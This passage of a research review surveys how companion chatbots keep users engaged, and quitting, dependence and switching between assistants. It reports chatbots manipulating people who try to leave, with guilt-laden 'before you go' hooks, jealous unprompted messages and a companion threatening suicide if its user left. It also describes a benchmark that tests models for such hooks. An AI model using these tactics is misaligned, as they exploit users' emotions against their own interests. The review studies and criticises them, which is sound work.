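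Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "before you go" hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor the expectation of an enjoyable conversation explained the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and people reported their feelings only after the conversation ended.

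In a second experiment, with 1,160 American adults, the "before you go" hook worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. People who received it were more curious than people who got a plain goodbye (about 68 points out of 100, compared with 51), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. Both conversations were short, however, and guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

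Participants in these experiments were doing a paid task and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has to get up at six might respond differently. Staying an extra minute in one session also isn't a sign of dependence. The researchers didn't check whether people came back the next day or found it harder to stay away.

### What the tactics could cost a company

A hook that annoys people may hurt the company more than it helps. In another experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a companion app, read a short exchange that ended in one of the same replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

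| Reply to the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) | Intention to criticise the app to others (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain goodbye | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 (no clear difference) | 39.2 (no clear difference) |
| Fear of missing out | 43.0 (no clear difference) | 35.6 (no clear difference) |

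The emotional neglect reply looks like a poor choice for a company, since it kept people only 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye and made many of them want to leave for good. The "before you go" hook kept people longest and had no measurable downside. A company that tested several replies and kept whichever did best on both measures would probably choose that hook.

In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in the experiment rated all five replies, including "before you go", as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding it much.

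People might mind these hooks more if they encountered them every night. In a 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues write that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. A user who has learned that the "one more thing" is never worth hearing may close the app. But nobody in these experiments received the same hook twice, so the experiments don't show how quickly people learn.

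### Design or role play

The audit shows what the apps wrote but not why. A company might have instructed its chatbot to resist goodbyes, or trained it on signals that reward longer conversations. But a model trained on many novels can also produce a lover who begs someone to stay, especially when playing that kind of character. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the manipulation may come from the characters rather than from company instructions.

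De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of these replies in Flourish as evidence that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. Flourish shows that an app can avoid them, but people also use it for different purposes than the other apps. Chai's result suggests the opposite. Chai had openly trained reward models to predict whether users would write again, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five companion apps. The researchers reached Chai's chatbots through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app, and one company is weak evidence. Still, rewarding long conversations doesn't seem to be enough to produce these replies.

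*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts a chatbot's behaviour as a dark pattern if it manipulates or deceives users, whether a developer planned it or it emerged from training. This definition makes sense for protecting users, who are delayed equally in both cases, but it is less useful for deciding whom to blame. Still, a company can check how its chatbot responds to goodbyes by running a few hundred test conversations, so ignorance is a poor excuse for leaving the behaviour in place.

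### Guilt in longer relationships

Guilt didn't explain why people kept talking to Jessie, but they had been talking for only 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, most for at least three months. Some used companion apps, and others used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

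Several participants described companions that asked to be looked after. One woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Participants said they felt obliged to respond to such pleas. This fits the sociologist Sherry Turkle's view, quoted by Karpas, that people are wired to respond to objects that seem to need their care.

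The pleas could become much worse when someone tried to end the relationship. One woman wanted to leave a Character.AI companion that had insulted her and objected to her clothes. It answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She left, and told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship.

A user of the app had created that companion from a book character with a mental illness. The threat may therefore have come from the model playing that character, and it failed to keep the customer. But a company that lets people publish such characters can still prevent the characters from threatening suicide.

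Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. They suggest, though, that experiments with people new to a chatbot may understate how much guilt affects those who have come to love one.

### Closing questions and cliffhangers

Most hooks are gentler and appear long before anyone says goodbye. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported that their companions ended each reply with a question. One man told his companion, which ran on Grok, that he had been feeling low and then that its words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked whether he felt "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. When another man was leaving for school, his companion said it wanted to hear about his day that evening.

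A closing question isn't always a hook. A tutor has to ask whether the pupil has understood, and an assistant booking a flight has to ask for the date. When Meta's training on "love" reactions halved the number of follow-up questions, it may well have removed some useful ones. A rough test is whether the user needs to answer to get what they came for. Someone booking a flight needs to say which city they are leaving from, but probably doesn't need to respond to an offer of fun facts about airports.

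It is unclear how much ordinary closing questions prolong conversations. The nearest evidence is Jessie's "pressure to respond" reply, which kept people 39 seconds longer than a plain goodbye, but that reply was as much a reproach as a question. Companies may also have a direct financial reason to suggest what users should ask next. Shi, Xiao and colleagues cite reports that AI search services have tested "sponsored follow-up questions" as advertisements.

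Cliffhangers hold something back rather than ask for something. "Before you go" is a small example, and De Freitas describes another in which a companion offers to show the user a selfie. Some apps reward long conversations more openly. According to earlier research that Chen and Hiniker cite, the companion on Nika AI writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

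### Messages nobody asked for

A hook can also reach people who aren't using the app. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants went to visit her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. "I could be better," it wrote. She disliked its possessiveness. When another participant's companion wrote first, she suspected the platform was trying to nudge her into chatting, but also thought the companion might need the company.

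Unprompted messages are better evidence of design than pleading replies. A language model produces text only when other software calls it, so a developer must have decided that the app would message users, and when. More generally, the risks depend heavily on the interface as well as the underlying model, according to a report described in the Social Science Research Council's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*.

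Whether such a message is a dark pattern depends on what the user agreed to. Someone who asks for a reminder to practise Spanish at seven wants the interruption, but a user who gets a jealous message during a weekend away probably doesn't, though it may still bring them back to the app.

### How response speed affects the next question

A chatbot can also keep people talking by answering quickly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Long answers take longer to write, so the researchers isolated the effect of speed by using delays caused by busy servers, which made similar answers from the same model arrive at different speeds.

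A little over 20% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange reduced that chance by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits, so making an already quick answer a second faster may make little difference. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share, people were also less likely to continue after a delay.

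Response speed had no detectable effect on the votes. A company that asked people which answer they preferred could therefore miss the effect of waiting on how much they used the product.

Waiting for a reply gives people a moment to remember that they were going to bed, and a faster chatbot removes that moment. Speed is still not a dark pattern, since people generally want their answers soon. The study doesn't show whether the questions lost to waiting were useful or idle, so it would be hard to justify slowing a chatbot down for everyone's benefit.

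The fastest display isn't the most popular, either. Compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of showing a new one gradually as the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters called the instant version more superficial and more often incorrect.

### Testing models for hooks

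In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop a code of conduct for chatbots, with advice from psychologists and people who work on safety at AI companies, and test whether models follow it. Among other things, the code prohibits chatbots from flattering users, claiming human experiences or using engagement hooks, such as cliffhangers, encouragement to return and more warmth than the request calls for. An adult can override the rules, for instance by asking for role play.

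The test uses 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 come from real WildChat conversations, and the rest are rewritten versions of real messages. Each model answers every message once. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then checks the answer against the rules that the message could easily lead a chatbot to break. About 16% of the 3,147 checks concern hooks. The benchmark's website, *Evaluating Undesirable Dynamics In AI*, lists 228 hook checks for the real messages alone.

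The researchers chose messages that had led older models to break the rules. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of a chatbot's everyday replies are objectionable. The table gives results across all the rules for the four newest models tested, all from September 2026.

| Model | Rules broken in first replies | Rules broken in longer conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
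| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

Grok 4.7 also did best on hooks. Across all 26 models, the judge found a hook in about 49% of the replies it checked for one, and the worst model's rate was more than 50 percentage points above Grok 4.7's. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in 36.3% of cases, and longer reasoning before answering barely changed that. The range suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce hooks if they choose to. Grok 3, released only 19 months before Grok 4.7, had the worst overall score.

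Hooks seem to matter more as a conversation continues. For the longer test, Huang and colleagues looked for WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they found. A test of first replies alone can therefore miss many hooks. The rates in the last column of the table are higher partly because a model had several chances to break each rule.

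The results for hooks are less reliable than the overall ranking. When GPT-5.4 judged the same replies, it found hooks in 79% of them. In a small check, two human readers gave the same verdict on hooks in 95% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the readers' verdicts 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, which is little better than guessing.

When the researchers rephrased a user's message without changing its meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any rule. Some of those changes may have come from random variation in the model's replies rather than from the rewording. A difference of a few points between two models on hooks therefore means very little.

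The benchmark also measures only what models write, so it doesn't show whether a real user would have stayed. It can't cover notifications because they don't appear in a single reply.

### Which hooks people recognise

Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, with one manipulative and one neutral reply in each pair. The manipulative replies covered prolonged engagement and other kinds of manipulation. Participants readily objected to replies that claimed false authority, pried into private matters or turned sexual. They often missed flattery, politeness and unnecessary length, or accepted them as the way chatbots normally talk, especially when concentrating on a task. An ordinary assistant can also use these habits to keep a conversation going without anyone complaining.

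Most participants resisted replies that they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some replies they recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some participants blamed the company and its developers for the manipulation, some the model, and some the user.

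## Cutting down and quitting: habit, dependence and well-being

Users can close a chat in seconds, even when its messages urge them to stay, but quitting means staying away for weeks. In experiments, most ordinary users manage this without much trouble, and in one experiment it made them slightly less lonely. People who post in forums about quitting describe a much worse experience.

### Two weeks without AI

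Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment from May to July 2026 in which a browser extension blocked AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The one-day group was the comparison group. It gave up AI too, partly to make the two groups less likely to differ in what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Participants answered surveys about their mood and social lives before and during the two weeks. On most other days, they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had worked.

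| Outcome during the two weeks | Two-week group compared with one-day group (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (uncertain) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (no clear difference) |
| Emotional state | No clear difference |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile, which few people would notice. The lack of any effect on mood is a little surprising, since Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which giving up social media improved well-being.

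Hardly any participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, so the most likely explanation is that it had replaced small practical exchanges. Some people in the two-week group described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In their written answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and 9.2% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% noticed an improvement in their social lives, and the same share noticed little or no change. A chatbot may therefore replace some human contact even when it doesn't simulate friendship.

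Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the drop didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. If so, a company that looked only at daily minutes would have trouble telling which users might benefit from a break.

The evidence on loneliness is modest. If abstaining made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Fewer people in the one-day group completed the final survey (74%, compared with 86% of the two-week group), perhaps because they could earn a bonus of only $5.71 for abstaining, rather than $80. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this difference in dropout. But participants knew how long they had abstained, and someone who has just spent two weeks without AI may be inclined to look for benefits.

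Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure, although neither difference had been clear at the end of the abstinence period. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered this follow-up survey.

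The two-week group also reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but ChatGPT logs didn't clearly confirm this. In the logs, the two-week group's time fell by an average of 68 minutes over two weeks, or about five minutes a day. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or they may have cut down on other assistants, which the logs don't cover.

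Stopping seems to have been manageable for most participants. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% abstained throughout. The rest slipped at least once despite the blocking software and the bonus, though some may have slipped only once, to finish a report for example. Everyone in the group had also agreed beforehand to stop for $40 a week.

### Whether a companion becomes a habit

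If companion apps were strongly habit-forming, people who tried one for a few weeks would tend to keep using it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued.

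| | Replika | Word games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who answered | 65 | 65 |
| Continued at all after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still using it four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Word games are a demanding comparison because a new puzzle every morning gives people a reason to come back, and some participants may have played them already. Even so, of the people paid to talk to Replika every day for three weeks, only about one in eleven was still talking to it afterward. That fits De Freitas and colleagues' observation that many companion apps eventually lose most of their users.

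The result is less reassuring about people who go looking for a companion, because these participants had signed up for a paid study and might never have downloaded Replika otherwise. The researchers also asked them not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying, which probably kept some of the conversations shallow. The figures measure continued use, not dependence, so they can't show whether any of the six remaining Replika users were struggling to stop.

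Using Replika for three weeks had no clear effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company or support than people who played a word game (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but the difference had disappeared by the end. The early difference could mean that the chatbot made people want more human company, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

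People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had done more for their relationships, but they scored no differently on a separate measure of social health. The researchers also compared 31 psychologically vulnerable users with 47 others and found no difference in how strongly they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

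Guingrich and Graziano also describe two earlier studies that found little sign of dependence. In a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, those who were encouraged to use chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. In a three-week study of 118 people by Croes and Antheunis, participants liked the chatbot Mitsuku less over time and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much cruder than today's companion chatbots, so that result may not apply to them.

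### Voice, topic and time in the ChatGPT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence more directly in their 28-day trial. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. People given personal topics might discuss what they were most grateful for, and those given non-personal topics might discuss how historical events had shaped modern technology.

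Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. The largest of these differences, between the engaging voice and text, was 0.11 points on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but slightly less dependent.

The advantages of voice faded as daily use increased. At high levels of use, people who used the neutral voice reported less contact with other people and more problematic use than those who used text. The engaging voice didn't have this disadvantage, which doesn't fit the idea that a more humanlike chatbot must be worse for people.

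Across all the groups, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they saw less of other people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and dependent people had been near the start, but people chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. The link therefore doesn't establish a cause, as OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research. For example, a man whose partner moves out in the second week may both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer.

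Comparing voice and text users who spent the same amount of time could make voice look better than it is, because voice itself made people talk for longer. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, and perhaps lonelier to begin with, whereas that amount of use was typical with the engaging voice.

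The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the month, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Few participants resembled the people researchers worry about most. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 out of 5.

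OpenAI's data from ordinary use covers much heavier users, but those users chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, text conversations contained more of these signs.

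One analysis counted conversations and the other counted messages, which may account for some of the contrast. But a simple explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similar self-selection could also explain some of the link between heavy use and dependence.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The heaviest users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress about these changes.

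### Confiding in a companion

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In one experiment that De Freitas describes, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite several studies in which chatbots briefly improved people's mood or relieved loneliness. The findings of their own study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, are less encouraging for people who rely on chatbots for company.

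One survey covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than people who used the app just as intensively for other reasons. Well-being here covered satisfaction with life, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging.

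The difference was larger among people who were willing to tell the chatbot more about themselves. Confiding more was associated with lower well-being among people who mainly wanted companionship (a coefficient of −0.30) and with very slightly higher well-being among users with other main purposes (0.08). This pattern was clear only when the researchers classified people by their stated purpose, and was weaker and uncertain when they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot.

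Zhang and colleagues also found a larger gap in well-being between the two groups among intensive users. The coefficients imply that companionship users had about the same well-being at every level of intensity, while among everyone else, more intensive users reported higher well-being.

Stanford University (2026), summarizing the research, reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with smaller social networks. But in the paper's analysis of all users, more intense use was associated with higher well-being, especially for people with small networks. The paper does show that these people were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and that doing so didn't appear to make up for having few friends.

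Confiding in a companion chatbot went with worse well-being, although confiding in another person usually goes with better well-being. One possible reason is that a chatbot can't confide in return or check on someone the next day, as a friend would. Another is that people confide more when they are already suffering. Of the topics in the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

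*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults from four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people became more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier later. Following people over time can show which came first, so this is better evidence than a single survey, but something else in their lives could still have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

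An AI companion can relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave someone lonelier in the long term. A conversation with it may cheer them up on Tuesday night but replace the phone call that would have led to seeing a friend on Saturday. Experiments lasting three or four weeks have mostly been too short to detect this. Kirk and colleagues found that a friendlier chatbot had almost no effect on emotional or social health after a month. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic one slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social contact without affecting their mood.

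### What people who struggle to quit describe

Experiments that recruit ordinary users include few people who have tried to stop and failed. To find such people, Shen, Huang and colleagues searched Reddit for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They analysed 334 of them from 14 forums and sorted most into three groups (*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, 2026).

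- **Role play (125 cases).** These users became absorbed in stories they created with chatbots, often involving celebrities or characters from films and television. Some already had a tendency to daydream so much that it interfered with their lives, and the chatbot made the daydreams more vivid.
- **Companionship (86 cases).** These users became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or substitute therapist. Many described being lonely. One had moved away, gone for years without much kindness from anyone, and cried at the chatbot's replies.
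- **Endless questioning (13 cases).** These users kept asking for information long after they had stopped needing it, while telling themselves they were being productive. One found ordinary web searching unsettling because articles took so long to get to the point.

Role play was the largest group, although much of the research on dependence concerns companionship. The two can overlap, since a user may fall in love with a character in the story. In such cases the researchers had to decide which seemed more important. Another 110 posts and comments didn't fit clearly into any group. Endless questioning may be undercounted, because someone who asks ChatGPT questions all evening may think of it as work and never post about addiction.

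Shen and colleagues report that the users all found a chatbot could give them almost exactly what they wanted with very little effort. They call this the "AI genie" phenomenon. A user who is bored with one story can start another in seconds, so there is no natural stopping point like the end of a television series or a friend going home. Several users said they could not resist trying out each new plot idea.

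Many users had tried to quit. One repeatedly deleted and reinstalled an app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Another kept deleting their ChatGPT account and returning. Two who were trying to abstain dreamed about using a chatbot, and one of them woke up believing they had broken their streak.

Some users also objected to Character.AI's warning that, if they deleted their accounts, they would lose their characters, chats and memories, along with "the love that we shared". It is reasonable to warn people that deletion is permanent, but the mention of love makes closing an account seem like ending a relationship. One user called the message manipulative and thought it would make children change their minds at the last moment.

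### What helped them

Shen and colleagues found 79 posts and comments that rated a way of cutting down. The table shows the four most common approaches.

| Approach | Number of ratings | What users reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping or reducing use directly, for example by deleting the app | 28 | 13 found it helpful, 15 didn't |
| Similar activities without AI, such as writing stories or role play with people | 12 | Nearly all role-play users found it helpful |
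| Taking up hobbies | 8 | Nearly all role-play users found it helpful |
| Spending time with people | 7 | All 4 companionship users found it helpful, and none of the 3 role-play users did |

For role-play users, the two kinds of substitute activity together helped in 18 of 19 cases. This makes sense if they missed the story. One person suggested choosing hobbies to match the characters, such as cooking for someone whose stories involved chefs. A companionship user who had deleted the app credited old friends, new ones and more time socialising.

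Deleting an app removes the cue and adds a small delay, but it doesn't give the user anything else to do at eleven at night, which may be why deletion alone so often failed. Deletion is also the first thing most people would try, so many of those attempts may have been half-hearted, while people who took up writing or contacted old friends may have been more determined.

The numbers are far too small to recommend a treatment. People whose first attempt worked may never have posted, and those who gave up may have stopped visiting the forums. Users were not randomly assigned an approach, and Shen and colleagues counted posts and comments rather than people, so one person could appear more than once. Their results are still a reason to test different kinds of help for different users.

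### Whether this is addiction

Neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11, the main manuals for diagnosing mental disorders, includes chatbot addiction. The nearest model is gaming disorder, which the ICD-11 defines as impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm. These typically have to persist for 12 months. The DSM-5 lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including withdrawal, failed attempts to control use and lying about time spent gaming, and requires at least five within 12 months.

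Shen and colleagues used the psychologist Mark Griffiths's more general description of behavioural addiction, which has six components. They found that 197 of the posts and comments they analysed described symptoms.

| Component | Meaning | Share of those 197 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% |
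| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 23% |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | 19% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Not among the symptoms reported |

They regard this as support for treating chatbot addiction as a real behavioural addiction. But the match is partly a result of their method. They searched for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", kept posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, and then classified those posts using Griffiths's components. The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and that their work or relationships suffer. They are weaker evidence of a distinct disorder, because nobody examined the users or checked whether something else, such as depression, could explain their symptoms.

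*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues against calling heavy or habitual use of ChatGPT an addiction. It points out that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that researchers have previously treated everyday behaviour as a disease. It argues that the label would require convincing evidence of impaired control and harmful consequences. At least four questionnaires for measuring ChatGPT addiction already existed, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders.

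Borrowed criteria can give misleading results because people use chatbots to get things done. The scale in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, adapted from a smartphone addiction questionnaire, includes the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence." A student with an essay due in an hour might agree strongly during an outage, but they would also be upset if their laptop broke. Another item, about having tried and failed to spend less time on AI, is a much better measure of impaired control. Adding the two scores together makes it harder to tell reliance on a useful tool from compulsive use.

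*Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, reports that widely used scales of this kind score between 0.87 and 0.92 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently. But consistent answers don't show what the items measure. The review finds that the scales cover different things, from academic reliance on AI to emotional dependence on a chatbot, and that they rely too heavily on self-reports.

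The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off, so researchers can use it to rank people but not to identify who has a disorder. If they used such a scale to estimate how many people are "addicted", the result would depend on the cut-off they chose.

Reviews have been cautious about diagnosing chatbot addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a survey of research on problematic AI use, finds that many studies use the language of behavioural addiction even though no official diagnosis exists. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, discusses how attachment and instant rewards might lead vulnerable people to use chatbots compulsively, but does not propose a formal diagnosis. The review of 12 studies that Dolan described concluded that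 the studies didn't establish a distinct behavioural addiction. Even a Psychiatric Times (2025) commentary that calls chatbot addiction an existential threat to humanity considers it far too early to add the diagnosis to diagnostic manuals.

"Dependence" describes the worst of the Reddit accounts well enough, but using the word doesn't settle the dispute. Researchers could learn more by recruiting people who have repeatedly failed to quit, having clinicians assess them for other conditions, and following them for at least a year. A deactivation experiment with some of these people would need medical support and a safe way to drop out, but it would show much more about dependence than one limited to people who are happy to stop for $40 a week.

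## Switching to another assistant

A person who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini can still do nearly everything they did before, so switching should be much easier than quitting. Trying a rival takes a minute and is usually free. Most people who use AI assistants have tried more than one, but in the largest recent survey, more than half still relied on a single assistant for every kind of task.

### Better, or just costly to leave

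Several things can keep a user with one provider. The assistant may have stored facts about them and months of past conversations. They may have learned which prompts work with it, or they may open it out of habit. They may have paid for a year in advance. The assistant may have come installed on their phone, so they would have to find and download another to switch. They may also be fond of one model's manner, which no other company offers.

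It is also possible that the assistant is simply the best one for them. Suppose a user values their current assistant at *v*<sub>A</sub> dollars a month and a rival at *v*<sub>B</sub>, and the prices are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. Let *s* be the switching cost, spread over the months they expect to use the rival. They stay if

(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>) + *s* ≥ *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>.

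Suppose both assistants cost $20 a month, and the one Anna and Ben use goes up to $25. Anna finds it worth $6 a month more than the rival and could switch without any trouble. Ben thinks the two are equally good, but he would need to save $6 a month to make up for losing his history and having to explain things again. Both stay, so they look the same in the company's retention figures. If a new tool could move Ben's history for him, only Ben would leave.

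Attachment to a model's manner is hard to place in this scheme. A user who enjoys a warm style gets something of value, like Anna. But if the warmth matters to them mainly because of their past conversations with the model, a new user wouldn't miss it, and it is more like Ben's lost history.

### How many people use more than one

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

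| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% |

The shares for ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 163%, so at least 63% of these people used both within a month. Four in five had tried a second assistant at some point, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task, such as Claude for code and ChatGPT for recipes. That figure may understate how much people mix assistants, because Zou asked for one main assistant for each kind of task. Someone who puts every question to both ChatGPT and Gemini, and slightly prefers ChatGPT each time, counts as relying on one.

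These results suggest that trying another assistant is easy. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to move to one permanently, because a person can spend an evening with Gemini and find everything still in place in ChatGPT the next morning.

Zou also asked people why they used their main assistant. Claude's main users gave the highest ratings to how well it suited them (4.0 out of 5) and the lowest to habit (3.3), and 51% of them split their tasks. Gemini's main users were the least likely to split tasks (38%), yet they gave switching costs the lowest rating of any group (2.9). Evidently, people can stay with one assistant without feeling that it would be hard to leave. This might be because Gemini comes with many phones, but the survey didn't test the effect of default placement. People also may not be good at noticing their own habits.

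A smaller survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), found even more mixing. It recruited people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit. Of 170 active users, 17.6% had used only one platform in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. The closest comparison to the 17.6% in Zou's figures is the one in five who had never tried a second assistant, which is nearly the same share. The survey didn't measure how people divided their tasks, and its respondents were unusually keen, with about 80% using a chatbot daily.

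Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, since a user can just open another browser tab. But they also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%, and the answers give some reason to doubt that claim.

| Response to a 25% price rise | Share of paying ChatGPT users |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
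| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

In the same survey, average satisfaction with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek was almost identical, at about 3.8 out of 5. If the three were interchangeable and switching had no downside, hardly anyone would pay the extra 25%. Those who would pay may be like Anna, with good reasons to prefer ChatGPT that don't show up in an average, or like Ben. The question was also hypothetical, and people often overestimate how readily they would cancel something.

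People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first assistant sets the standard for later ones. But people who started elsewhere could equally have had different tastes from the beginning.

### Memory as something to lose

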